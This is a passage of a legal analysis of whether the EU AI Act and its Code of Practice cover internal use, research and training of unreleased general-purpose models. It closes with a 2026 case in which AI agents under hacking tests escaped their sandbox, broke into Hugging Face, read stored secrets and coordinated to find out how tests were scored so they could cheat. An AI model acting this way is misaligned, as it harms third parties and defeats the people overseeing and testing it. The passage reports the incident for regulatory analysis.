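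Those who favour coverage do not treat the question as settled. Andrš, whom The EU AI Act Newsletter identifies as a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, warns that companies cannot assume that models kept in-house are out of scope, which is a weaker claim than saying they are in scope. Pistillo still calls the matter an open question.

There is a strong argument that a company using its own AI *system* internally in the EU puts it into service. It is arguable that this also places the *model* on the market, and the argument is stronger for systemic-risk models because of the word "always" and the Commission's 2024 reading. A laboratory that ignores this second argument risks an investigation by the AI Office but would have a real chance of winning in court.

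### What the Code of Practice asks about internal use

The Code cannot settle this dispute. The European Commission explained during drafting that the Code should not define the Act's key concepts. But once a model is within the Act's scope, the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to tell the AI Office a good deal about how they use the model internally.

Signatories must write a Model Report, a document for the AI Office about a model's risks and safeguards. Measure 7.1 requires them to describe how they have used the model and how they expect others to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They must also describe the versions on the market or in use and any differences in safeguards between them. If staff work with a version that lacks the public model's restrictions, the company should therefore report the difference.

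Under Measure 7.3, the report must outline the techniques and resources, including other AI models and systems, that the company plans to use to develop the model further over the next six months. Appendix 1.3 of the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, so signatories have to test for it. The Code's glossary defines the use of a model to include use by the signatory itself, and under Measure 4.2 signatories may proceed with such use only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable.

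Signatories must submit the Model Report before they place a model on the market, and this timing limits what the AI Office learns. If a company uses a model internally for months before releasing it in the EU, the report can describe that use but arrives after most of it. If the model never leaves the company, the duty to report depends on whether internal use counts as placing on the market, which is disputed. The AI Office might still learn of such a model indirectly, if the company names it under Measure 7.3 as a tool for improving a public model.

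### Engineers in Dublin

Suppose an American laboratory has a systemic-risk model that it has not released. Whether the Act covers the laboratory's internal use is in question only if the model is new. If it were just a further-trained version of a model already sold in Europe, the Commission would treat the two as one model, and the duties would already apply.

The laboratory builds a coding assistant on the new model and gives it to its engineers, including forty in Dublin. This puts a system into service, which by itself brings few duties, but under Recital 97 the model also counts as placed on the market. The exemption for internal processes is unavailable under the Commission's 2024 text because this is a systemic-risk model, even if coding with it is not essential to the company's products.

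The AI Office's case may be stronger if the Dublin engineers work for a separate Irish company, because the American parent has then arguably supplied the model to another legal person. That would answer the objection that supply needs two parties, and the AI Office would depend less on the recital. The parent could reply that companies in one group are not a market, but it would then be asking the court to disregard a legal separation that it set up itself.

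If the model is on the market, the duties apply to the whole model. Article 55 covers risks from the model's use and does not limit this to use by European staff, so the laboratory must assess the risks of using it anywhere, including for research in California. A worldwide research programme could therefore come under review because of forty logins in Dublin.

The laboratory can avoid this result by not giving its EU offices access to the new model until release. The relevant evidence is its access logs and the contracts showing which company employs the engineers. If the Dublin office already has access, it is safer for the laboratory to notify the Commission and comply with the Article 55 duties while reserving the right to dispute them.

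### AI research that stays in California

Suppose that the same model runs experiments, writes training code and helps design its successor, that only staff in California have access, and that the servers are in the United States. The laboratory has not put a system into service in the Union or supplied a model there, so the integration rule does not apply. The recital's sentence about systemic-risk models does not change this, because a recital cannot extend the Act beyond the territorial limits in Article 2.

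The output rule may bring the system, though not the model, under the Act if the laboratory sends the system's research results to a team in Paris and the team uses them. A court is unlikely to accept the broader argument that the successor model is itself an output that Europeans use after release, because that reading would turn almost any foreign software tool into a regulated system as soon as something made with it reached Europe.

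When the successor is released in Europe, its provider must meet the model duties for it. The model that helped build the successor stays outside the Act unless the laboratory releases that model too. Of the three cases here, this one most concerns Stix and colleagues, and the Act covers it least.

The answer would change if the laboratory gave its EU staff access, and might change if it moved the work to European servers. An outsider would be unlikely to notice either change.

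### Screening customers' accounts

In the last case, the laboratory uses its unreleased model to read activity on customer accounts and suspend those that appear to belong to fraudsters or hackers. Some customers are individuals in France. No customer uses the model directly, but the Act is more likely to apply here than in the other two cases.

The screening and any suspension probably affect people's rights, because the screening involves reading what they have written and a suspension can cut them off from their stored work and a service they have paid for. The screening may also be essential to the service, if the laboratory could not safely offer its chatbot without it. Either would be enough to lose the exemption, whether or not the model poses systemic risk. The European Commission's FAQ on the Guidelines describes both kinds of internal process as examples of placing a model on the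 market.

Moving the screening to California may not avoid coverage. The FAQ refers to the rights of natural persons *in the Union*, which suggests that the customers' location matters, not the servers'. A developer could still argue, with some support from Article 3, that it has not supplied the model to anyone in Europe. But that argument would contradict the Commission's published interpretation, whereas no Commission text clearly points to coverage in the California research case.

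Smaller changes to the facts could matter. If the model only flags accounts and a person investigates before acting, the developer can argue that the reviewer's decision, not the model's flag, affects the customer's rights. That argument is weak if reviewers approve nearly every flag. If every account belongs to a company, the effect on individuals is less direct, and the AI Office would have to rely more on showing that the screening is essential to the service. If all the customers are American, the FAQ's wording on individual rights no longer applies, and the link to the EU market largely disappears.

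This case is also easier to discover than the other two. A customer who loses an account can ask why, and if the company replies that an automated system made the decision, the AI Office has a reason to ask which model the company used.

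## Deciding whether a research or testing exclusion applies

A laboratory whose internal use seems to trigger the Act can still argue that the work was research. Three provisions support that argument, and companies often treat them as one. Article 2(6) exempts certain systems and models based on their purpose. Article 2(8) exempts work on a system or model before it reaches the market or goes into service. Article 3(63) excludes some unreleased models from the definition of a general-purpose model. These provisions stop applying at different times, so a company that relies on the wrong one can lose its protection months before it notices.

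### What each provision exempts, and for how long

The scientific research exclusion covers systems and models built specifically for scientific research and development and put into service for that "sole purpose", according to the copy of Article 2 published by the law firm Hannes Snellman. It also covers their output and has no time limit. Pistillo's example of pure scientific experimentation is a model built by Google DeepMind and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute that simulates how a fruit fly walks and flies. Such a model could stay outside the Act indefinitely if nobody uses it for anything else.

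Publishing a model can end this exclusion. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, point out that Article 2(6) mentions putting into service but not placing on the market. They conclude that it covers in-house use and direct use by a research partner, but not uploading a model for anyone to download, which the main machine-learning conferences encourage. A university can argue that its upload is not a commercial activity, but Wernick and Meding expect that term to be read broadly enough to include professional research. The argument is much weaker for a company that publishes a model to attract developers.

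The pre-market exclusion in Article 2(8) covers "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before it reaches the market or goes into service. The word "scientific" does not appear, so ordinary product development qualifies. Recital 25, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, confirms this for "product-oriented" research and adds that a resulting system must still comply once it goes on sale or into service. Other EU law still applies, so a training run that falls outside the AI Act can still breach data protection law.

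The carve-out for pre-market models in Article 3(63) overlaps with the exclusion in Article 2(8), and *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) remarks that the Act excludes these models a second time "for some reason". But the Article 2(8) exclusion ends on either placing on the market or putting into service, while the Article 3(63) carve-out ends only on placing on the market. If a laboratory builds a tool on an unreleased model and puts the tool into service in Paris, the tool loses its exclusion on the plain words of Article 2(8). The model loses its carve-out only if a court accepts the integration rule in Recital 97, which treats the model as placed on the market once the tool is in service.

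| Provision | What it exempts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(6) | A system or model built and used only for science, and its output | Any other purpose; probably publication |
| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development work on a system or model | First supply on the EU market or, for a system, first use in the EU, including the company's own |
| Article 3(63) | The model's status as a general-purpose model | Placing on the market; probably also use for anything but research and development |

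Articles 2(6) and 2(8) seem to apply to general-purpose models, since a general-purpose model is an AI model in any ordinary sense. Wernick and Meding doubt this because both provisions say only "AI models" and the Act has separate research rules for general-purpose models. In ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, the research exception is an exception to "the definition", which from the recital's first sentence on means the definition of general-purpose models. The exception therefore seems to cover all general-purpose models, though Wernick and Meding take it to be a special exemption for those with systemic risk. The recital's last sentence requires compliance if the developer later places the model on the market.

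### Whether "scientific" covers commercial research

Article 2(6) is the most valuable of the three provisions because it can still apply after a system has gone into service. Laboratories therefore have good reason to call their work "scientific", a term the Act does not define.

Recital 25 contains the best clue to whether "scientific" research includes product development. It treats scientific and "product-oriented" research separately and gives the latter only the pre-market exclusion. There would have been little point in a separate rule for product development if "scientific" already included it.

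Pistillo looks for the boundary between scientific research and product research in REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, which also distinguishes the two. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product research aims to develop a product or the substance itself, for example by scaling up production in a pilot plant. Pistillo takes two tests from these definitions, one of scale and one of purpose.

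Two kinds of AI research would probably pass both. One uses "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a fault, such as a hidden objective, in order to study it. The other is interpretability research, which studies how a network computes its answers. OpenAI trained models resembling the outdated GPT-2 with most of their weights forced to zero, which made the computations easier to follow. A project to use a company's chips more efficiently, or to patch a weakness in its current models, would count as product research.

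The scale test is hard to apply to AI because nobody has set an equivalent of one tonne for models, and some plainly scientific projects are enormous. Pistillo's own counterexample is the Large Hadron Collider, where about 3,000 authors signed the paper announcing the Higgs boson. Purpose is the better test, but it can be unclear, because a team may study a new training method out of curiosity and the company may adopt it two years later for its flagship model. A court would probably ask what the team was trying to do when it built the model and put it to use, because Article 2(6) mentions both moments.

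A laboratory might prefer a comparison with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, because one of its recitals counts applied research, privately funded research and "technological development" as scientific. This supports the view that companies can do scientific research. Wernick and Meding cite a commentator who accepts that a unit such as Google Health might sometimes qualify under Article 2(6) of the AI Act. But "technological development" would include most product research, which the AI Act deals with separately in Recital 25. The safer conclusion is that a privately funded project can qualify unless the results are intended for a product.

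According to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a Commission notice, stakeholders have asked how the exclusions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) work in practice, especially for pre-clinical research and product development.

### Whether "sole purpose" survives a second job

Suppose a laboratory in Paris trains a small model to study deception. An engineer on the product team later discovers that the model is good at finding bugs and starts using it on the company's billing software. The model now has a second purpose, but the exclusion in Article 2(6) requires research to be its sole purpose.

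The article does not allow for minor exceptions. A court might overlook an afternoon's experiment, but it is hard to see how it could overlook regular use. If the laboratory restored the original purpose by stopping the billing work, it could fairly argue that the exclusion applies again from that date, though it would still have to account for the months of billing work.

Most frontier models fail to qualify at an earlier step, because the exclusion in Article 2(6) also depends on why the developer built the model. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and a company that trains one at great expense usually means to sell it. Giving a copy to scientists does not change why the company trained it. Recital 109 seems more generous, since it would excuse people who either develop or use a model for scientific research. Pistillo rejects that reading, arguing that a recital cannot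 override the article, which requires both.

A purpose-built scientific system based on a general-purpose model is a harder case. If a chemistry institute builds a laboratory assistant on a commercial model and uses it only for its own experiments, the assistant may qualify for the exclusion even though the model does not. Pistillo leaves this open but notes that Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems *or* AI models", which suggests that each can qualify on its own. The rules would then not apply to the institute's assistant, but the commercial developer would keep its duties for the model.

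For the exclusion in Article 3(63), the words "sole purpose" appear only in the recital, not in the article itself. A developer could therefore argue that a model counts as "used for research" however much other work it does. That reading would let a company keep any unreleased model out of the definition by running one experiment a month, so a court would have good reason to read the article in light of the recital and reject the argument. A narrower argument, that writing production code is itself "development", has a better chance. But "development" appears between "research" and "prototyping", which suggests it means work towards a finished model, not everything a software company does.

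### Whether a model that automates AI research is exempt

Whether the exclusions cover a model that helps to build its successor depends on whether the model is the subject of the research or a tool used to carry it out, which the word "research" alone does not make clear.

The exemption in Article 2(8) depends on which system or model is being worked on. It covers activity "regarding" one that nobody has yet put on the market or into service. If a laboratory uses model A to build model B, the work on B is exempt until B's own release or first use. Recital 25 makes it hard to extend the exemption to A on the ground that A's work is part of developing B. Under that recital, apart from systems that meet the scientific exclusion, "any other AI system" that a company may use for research and development stays subject to the Act. An AI research agent fits that description closely. The sentence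 mentions only systems, however, so the status of the model inside the agent is less settled.

Article 2(6) can exempt a tool only if it is built and used solely for science. An agent that looks for ways to make the next commercial model more capable is doing product research, however scientific its methods. Pistillo raises the possibility that "scientific research and development" was never meant to include AI research on AI. An agent built only to test hypotheses about how networks represent language might qualify, provided it is a specialised tool and its findings are not meant for the company's training pipeline.

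Article 3(63) is the provision that best supports the developer, because a model that automates research is literally "used for research". But if a court accepts the integration rule, the developer loses that protection as soon as the agent is put into service in the EU.

The developer can object that this leaves the carve-out with almost no effect, because researchers rarely use a bare model and would lose the protection whenever they connected one to an interface. The definition of putting into service answers much of that objection, because it requires supply for the system's *intended purpose*. A researcher who connects a model to a test program to measure its error rate is not using a finished system for its purpose, but one who leaves the agent to run a list of experiments overnight probably is.

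### Two readings of how the provisions fit together

Pistillo argues that the exclusions and the triggers fit together without gaps. Article 2(8) keeps development work outside the Act before anyone uses the system. Once the developer puts the system into service, even if only for its own staff, the Act applies. Article 2(6) then exempts the few systems and models that serve only science. On this reading, Article 2(8) is hardly an exception, since it covers a period when the Act would not yet apply anyway.

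The opposite reading, that everything a laboratory does in-house is exempt until release, has respectable support. Wernick and Meding report that the Commission says on its website the Act does not apply to "any activities related to AI research, testing, and development" before a product is marketed "or put into operation". They also cite the legal scholar Mantelero, who considers the Act largely inapplicable to research. According to the opening of Recital 25, the Act should not undermine research and development.

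The best argument for this reading is that laboratories often cannot separate use from testing. Anthropic gave its staff the early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 for "provisional internal use and evaluation". An engineer who asks such a version to fix a bug and reports that it deleted the wrong file has both done her job and tested the model. If her report leads to another round of training, her work was part of development. A lawyer for the laboratory would add that placing a model on the market is the only trigger in the articles for models, and that a model nobody outside the laboratory can obtain has not been placed on the market.

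For systems, this argument would exclude too much. The Article 2(8) exclusion ends when a system is put into service, which the Act defines to include the provider's own use. If staff feedback were enough to keep a system in testing, a developer could avoid that part of the definition for as long as it kept asking for comments. The Commission's statement does not support such a broad exclusion either, because "put into operation" describes internal use at least as well as it describes a sale.

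The contrary reading is much stronger for models, because the integration rule that would end the exemption appears only in a recital. It is strongest while evaluators are testing a model for faults, and it weakens as more staff depend on the model for their ordinary work. It gives little support to a company that uses an unreleased model to suspend customers' accounts, because that is neither research nor development.

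### Testing in real-world conditions

Under the last sentence of Article 2(8), in the text on agora.eto.tech, the pre-market exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Article 3(57) defines this as temporary testing of an AI *system* for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment. The aim must be to gather reliable data and to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A typical case is a company trying out recruitment software on real applicants.

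Under the same definition, such a test does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service if the company meets the conditions for testing in a regulatory sandbox, where an authority supervises the work, or those in Article 60, which covers high-risk systems outside a sandbox. Springlex's *Article 60 Testing of high-risk AI systems in real world conditions* lists what the provider's written plan must describe, including the objectives, method, people and places involved, duration and monitoring. A company that does not meet the conditions loses the exclusion and may also have put its system into service.

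The definition fits general-purpose models badly. "Intended purpose" is a term for systems and depends on what the provider writes in instructions and sales material. A general-purpose model has no single purpose of that kind. The definition also refers to checking conformity, but the relevant requirements are mainly those for high-risk systems.

A developer that tests a bare model outside its laboratory can therefore argue that the exception for real-world testing does not apply and the work remains exempt. The exception might cover models too, because the first sentence of Article 2(8) covers both systems and models. But the developer's argument is stronger, because the Act's definition of "testing in real world conditions" mentions only systems. Few tests outside the laboratory involve a bare model, however, because the tools a model needs to browse websites or run commands make it part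 of a system.

Even then, the definition may miss the most dangerous tests. If a company lets a coding agent repair real customers' software for a month, it is testing the agent for its intended purpose. If it asks the same agent to break into servers to find out how dangerous the agent is, hacking is presumably not the agent's intended purpose. It is also unclear whether a test is in real-world conditions when the developer planned a sealed environment and the agent got out. This question is behind the EU investigation that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes.

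Live data is a more common problem. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes that AI research commonly involves controlled deployment with live data, and warns that unclear terms could make the rules easier to avoid and also hinder legitimate work. A sensible test is whether the output affects anyone. A bank that runs last month's loan applications through a new system on a closed server and discards the results still seems to be doing laboratory testing. That is no longer the case if a loan officer sees the scores before deciding.

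### A decision sequence

A company should ask these questions separately for the model and for each system built on it.

1. Has the company already supplied this model or system on the EU market? If so, the pre-market exclusion and the carve-out in Article 3(63) are over. On the Commission's view that later versions belong to the same model, a new version does not bring them back.
2. Is anyone in the EU using the system for its intended purpose, including the company's own staff? If so, the pre-market exclusion has ended for that system. For the model inside it, the answer depends on the integration rule.
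3. If neither has happened, is the company testing the system outside a laboratory or simulation? If so, it should check Article 3(57) and, for a high-risk system, meet the conditions for a sandbox or Article 60. If not, Article 2(8) covers the work.
4. If the system is in use, did the company build it specifically for science, and does it use it for nothing else? Only two clear yeses support a claim under Article 2(6).
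5. If no exclusion applies, which duty does? Losing an exclusion creates no obligation by itself. The company still needs to find a trigger, a link to the EU and a duty that is already in force.

In the Paris example, the deception model passes the fourth question until the billing work begins. After that, the company must rely on the fifth question and may find that a small model with narrow abilities is not a general-purpose model anyway.

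### The records that support a claim

EU courts generally read exceptions narrowly, and a company that claims one should expect to prove the facts behind it. Records from the time are worth far more than an explanation written after an inquiry has begun. The most useful are:

- a project description, dated before training, that states the research question and who will use the results
- access logs showing which teams, in which countries, used each version, and when that use began
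- a log of the tasks people gave the model, with a note of any change of purpose and who approved it
- code records showing whether the model's work went into a commercial product or the training of a commercial model
- for each test, the network permissions, the data, and any contact with outside people or computers
- for real-world tests, the plan and any approval the authority gave
- contracts with research partners, and the date and licence of any publication

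The code records are the most likely to defeat a claim under Article 2(6). If the model's name appears on thousands of changes to the company's main product, the AI Office needs little else to show a purpose other than research, even if the project description calls the model a research tool. The laboratory could prevent this by blocking the research model's account from the product's code, which would also produce evidence to support its claim.

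## Whether duties apply during training, before release

Article 2(8) exempts work on a model, however capable, until its release or first use, but other provisions impose duties earlier. A provider must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the compute threshold, which is usually before training starts. It must also manage large-scale risks throughout the model's life, which in the Commission's view begins with training.

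In its early questions and answers on general-purpose models, the European Commission restated the exemption but wrote that certain duties "explicitly or implicitly pertain to the development phase" of models intended for the market. Its examples were notification, documentation of training and testing, and the risk duties in Article 55.

### Notification within two weeks

Under Article 52(1), a provider must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks after a model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". According to Recital 112, advance notice is possible because training takes a lot of planning and companies reserve computing power beforehand.

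Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider should estimate the total compute before it starts the main training run. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider has two weeks to notify. If not, it should keep tracking its compute for as long as it develops the model, because later training counts towards the total.

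A provider can argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, for instance by forecasting weak benchmark results. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on planned safeguards, because a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk.

The notification is short and mainly covers the amount of compute and how the provider estimated it. The AI Office therefore learns that a large model is coming but little about what the model will be able to do.

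### How to calculate the compute

For most large language models, the European Commission accepts a simple approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that a model learns from. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about six arithmetic operations per token, two to make a prediction and four to correct it. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs

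6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations,

which is above 10^25, so the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk. The estimate need only be accurate to within 30%.

A provider can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it uses. At half their peak speed, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which the Commission rates at 989 trillion operations a second each, would finish training this model in about 28 days and pass 10^25 operations on day 24. If the two weeks began only then, the provider could notify the Commission ten days after the run had ended.

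The compute total includes fine-tuning and generating any training data that is not publicly accessible. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model that it uses for distillation (teaching a smaller model to imitate a larger one).

### Why 10^25 catches less each year, and also more

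*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability about sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10^25 operations to train would take about 2.8 × 10^23 two years later (10^25 ÷ 36) and about 4.6 × 10^22 after three years. The three-year figure is below even the 10^23 operations that the Commission treats as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose.

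The AI Act's systemic-risk class is for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and the European Commission says this isn't a fixed level of ability. A model that only equals the best of two years ago is supposed to leave the class, even if it can still help someone write dangerous malware.

The threshold could also start to miss frontier models. A frontier model trained with just under 10^26 operations exceeds the EU threshold by less than a factor of ten. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer could train an equally capable model below the threshold about 15 months later. Developers may instead use the efficiency gains to train better models, which would keep the frontier above the threshold for longer. Frontier developers often keep their training compute secret, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a developer should have notified.

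The people who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had the opposite worry, that the threshold would catch too many models. In a July 2025 statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 within a few years, and they urged the Commission to update the threshold. Both worries can be right, because a fixed threshold catches many models that are no longer exceptional as training budgets grow, and misses some exceptional models as methods improve.

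Under Article 51(3), the Commission can move the threshold or add benchmarks and other indicators. It does this by adopting a delegated act, a legal measure that changes details of a law without a full new legislative procedure.

The Commission can also designate an individual model under Article 51(1)(b), on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's measured capabilities, its number of users and its access to tools. User numbers are more useful for assessing a released model than one in training. The provider's systemic-risk duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

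Designation only works if the Commission knows about the model. Suppose a company reaches the frontier with 8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the compute threshold. The model's capabilities put it in the systemic-risk class, so the duties apply. But under the Guidelines, unless a delegated act adds other triggers, a company must notify the Commission only if its model crosses the threshold or if it makes a very large modification to another company's model that is already in the class. The company in this example would have to decide for itself that it has these duties, and it wouldn't have to notify anyone.

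### When a model's life begins, and when it is still the same model

Recital 114 calls for measures along the "entire model's lifecycle", which the European Commission says begins with the large pre-training run, the main run on a large body of data that builds the model's general abilities. Smaller experiments before that run are not part of the lifecycle. Anything the provider later does to the model, or pays someone else to do, is part of the same lifecycle, whether before or after release.

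The Commission suggested in an earlier working paper that a provider could create a new model by modifying its own. The law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025) that the final text drops this idea.

The same-model rule affects which training the Act covers. If a company spends six months improving a model that it already sells in Europe, the risk duties apply to that training, because the model is on the market and the pre-market exemption has ended. If the company instead starts a fresh pre-training run, it begins a new model, and the exemption is available again. The Act therefore constrains the fresh run less, even though that run may well be the more dangerous project.

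Distillation makes the rule harder to apply. The Commission lists it among the techniques that make it difficult to say where one model ends, and responds by defining "model" broadly. But when it counts a distilled model's compute, it leaves out the compute used to train the parent. Suppose a company trains a parent model with 10^26 operations, keeps it in-house, and releases a small distilled version in Europe that took 5 × 10^24. The Guidelines support treating the two as one model or as separate models. If they are one model, the parent is already on the market and the duties cover its whole lifecycle. If they are separate, the small model is below the threshold and the parent is unreleased.

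If another company modifies the model, it becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change is significant. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example above, a third is 4 × 10^24 operations. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

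### What the Code of Practice adds during training

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) deals with the training period more directly than the Act does. It states in recital (a) that providers should assess and reduce systemic risks during development, including before release.

Under Measure 1.2, signatories run lighter tests, which can be automated, at trigger points they choose in advance, such as a certain amount of compute, a new stage of development or a wider group of users. The full risk assessment can wait until shortly before release, unless the lighter tests or an incident make one necessary sooner.

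Under Measure 4.2, signatories may continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, they must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before continuing. A company that may not continue development has to pause training, although the measure does not mention pausing a training run. Signatories largely determine how strict this requirement is, because they write their own criteria for acceptable risk and justify them to the AI Office.

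Under the Code, a signatory must also confirm its Framework, the document that describes how it manages systemic risk, within four weeks of notifying and at least two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. A signatory that notifies on time may therefore have to hand over its Framework while the model is still training.

None of this settles whether the Act itself applies during training, because a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to a model the Act does not cover.

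### Whether the duties bind before release

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* takes the broadest view, that duties covering a model's whole life apply from the start of its pre-training run. This view has good support. The words "will be met" in Article 52 and the reference to planning in Recital 112 make most sense for a model still in training, and Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development. The European Commission also acted on this view when it expected companies that were training or planning a systemic-risk model "with a view to" a later release to notify it within two weeks of 2 August 2025.

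A developer can argue that it has no duties until release. Article 2(8) exempts any development activity before a model reaches the market. Under Article 3(3), a company becomes a provider only by placing a model on the market, and Article 3(63) excludes models in development from the definition of a general-purpose model. Pistillo notes that under Recital 97 the duties apply "once" the model is on the market. On this reading, the words "will be met" could still apply to a company that releases a model at 8 × 10^24 operations and then plans further training that takes it past 10^25. Recital 112 weakens this argument because it refers to companies that plan their compute before training and know the total before the training ends, which describes a new model much better than an update.

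One compromise is that the duties begin at release but also cover the training that came before it. On this view, a company may train a model as it likes, but it may not release the model in Europe without records of the training and evidence that it dealt with risks during training. This is consistent with Article 2(8), because the breach occurs at release. The approach works well for documentation and fairly well for risk management. It doesn't work for notification, because the deadline will have passed months before release.

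Notification is therefore the duty most likely to apply during training, at least for a model the company intends to release in Europe. A court could well prefer the compromise for the risk duties. Pistillo leaves open whether Article 2(8) exempts all the usual stages of development, from planning through pre-training to post-training, or only some.

The European Commission promised to clarify how the duties apply during development, but Orrick found no significant explanation in the Guidelines. They set out when a model's life begins but don't reconcile that date with the exemption for development. They also don't explain what happens when a company's plans change. Those plans are decisive under the Commission's wording, which refers to models "intended for" the market and developed "with a view to" release. A company can truthfully say that it will decide on release only after seeing the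 finished model. In response, the AI Office could point to sales forecasts, statements to investors, or the company's release of its last five models in Europe.

### One training run with two endings

Suppose an American company that has signed the Code plans to train the model from the example above, with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and to sell it in Europe from September 2027.

| Date in 2027 | Event | What the Commission or the Code expects |
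|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The company reserves the chips and fixes the size of the run | The two weeks for notification begin |
| 15 February | It notifies on the last possible day | Compute estimate and method |
| 1 March | Pre-training starts | The model's life begins, and with it continuous risk assessment |
| 15 March | The run is half finished | Framework confirmed |
| 24 March | Compute passes 10^25 | The presumption of systemic risk takes effect |
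| 29 March | Pre-training ends and fine-tuning follows | Further light tests at the chosen trigger points |
| Before 1 September | The company prepares the launch | Full risk assessment and Model Report |

The systemic-risk duties could begin on any of three dates in this timeline. The first is 1 March, when the model's life begins. But the European Commission also says that a provider must meet these duties from the moment the model meets the condition for the systemic-risk class. Based on compute alone, that happens on 24 March. On the developer's reading, the duties begin on 1 September.

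#### The company releases the model

On 1 September the company becomes the model's provider under any reading of the Act, and the AI Office can ask for records of the training. If the company never notified the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as one with systemic risk and fine the company, and will consider the systemic-risk duties to have applied since 24 March.

By then it is too late to prevent anything that went wrong during training, and a fine would not recover stolen weights. During the run, the AI Office depends mostly on cooperation. The European Commission encourages providers to work with it informally while they train, and lists its formal powers as requesting information, evaluating models, requesting measures such as safeguards or a recall, and imposing fines. The list does not include ordering a training run to stop, and a recall is possible only once a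 model is on the market.

The AI Office has more influence if the company already sells models in Europe. When it uses its powers over those models, it can also ask about the new one. The company would probably answer, since it will need a working relationship with the AI Office in September. A start-up training its first model has less reason to answer.

#### The company never releases the model

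Suppose that in June the company decides to keep the model for its own researchers in California. It has not supplied the model to anyone in Europe, so on the literal definition it never becomes the model's provider. If it did not notify in February, the AI Office could argue that the duty arose then, while the company still planned a European launch, and that the later change of plan does not undo the breach. That case would be hard to win, because the Commission would have to fine the company as a provider even though it never met the literal definition of one.

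If the company did notify, the AI Office at least knows that the model exists. The Guidelines describe no procedure for withdrawing a notification and don't suggest that the company must report what it later does with the model. Under the Code, signatories protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them, but the company can argue that the Code no longer applies to a model outside the Act. The model may come under the Act if staff in the EU start using it, because that could count as placing it on the market.

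Unless lawmakers attach duties to the training run itself, a company may have no duties for an unreleased model, whether it deletes the model because it seems too dangerous or runs it for two years to build a successor.

A company that is undecided in February about releasing its model in Europe should still notify. The notification requires little more than a compute estimate and a description of the method, while missing the deadline could lead to a fine if the company later decides to release the model there.

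## Worked case: the AI agents that escaped testing in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and a second model that it never meant to release. The Act would probably have covered the incident if only GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part, but probably not if only the unreleased model had.

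### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI saw signs of trouble well before July. According to its technical report on the incident, the first came in late May, when agents in training runs got around their network restrictions and reached the internet. An internal team noticed at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the research network. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test, and the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

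Agents were on the internet again the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused a customer's application hosted by Modal, a cloud company, and a user's account at a service OpenAI does not name. Inside OpenAI, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

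Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI, a customer, asked the next day whether the breach had affected its own data. OpenAI connected the breach to its agents on 20 July, told Hugging Face the same day, and disclosed the link publicly on 21 July.

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, then spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counted roughly 1,200 agents that had found a way to communicate with each other, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, so that they could cheat on tasks they could not solve.

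The three investigators took no payment and say that OpenAI made no important redactions other than those they note. But they looked mostly at the week from 7 July, and OpenAI's response was outside their scope, so the account of the missed warnings relies on what OpenAI reported. Those warnings matter legally because a fine requires at least negligence, and a company that has seen its agents escape once will find it harder to argue that a second escape was unforeseeable.

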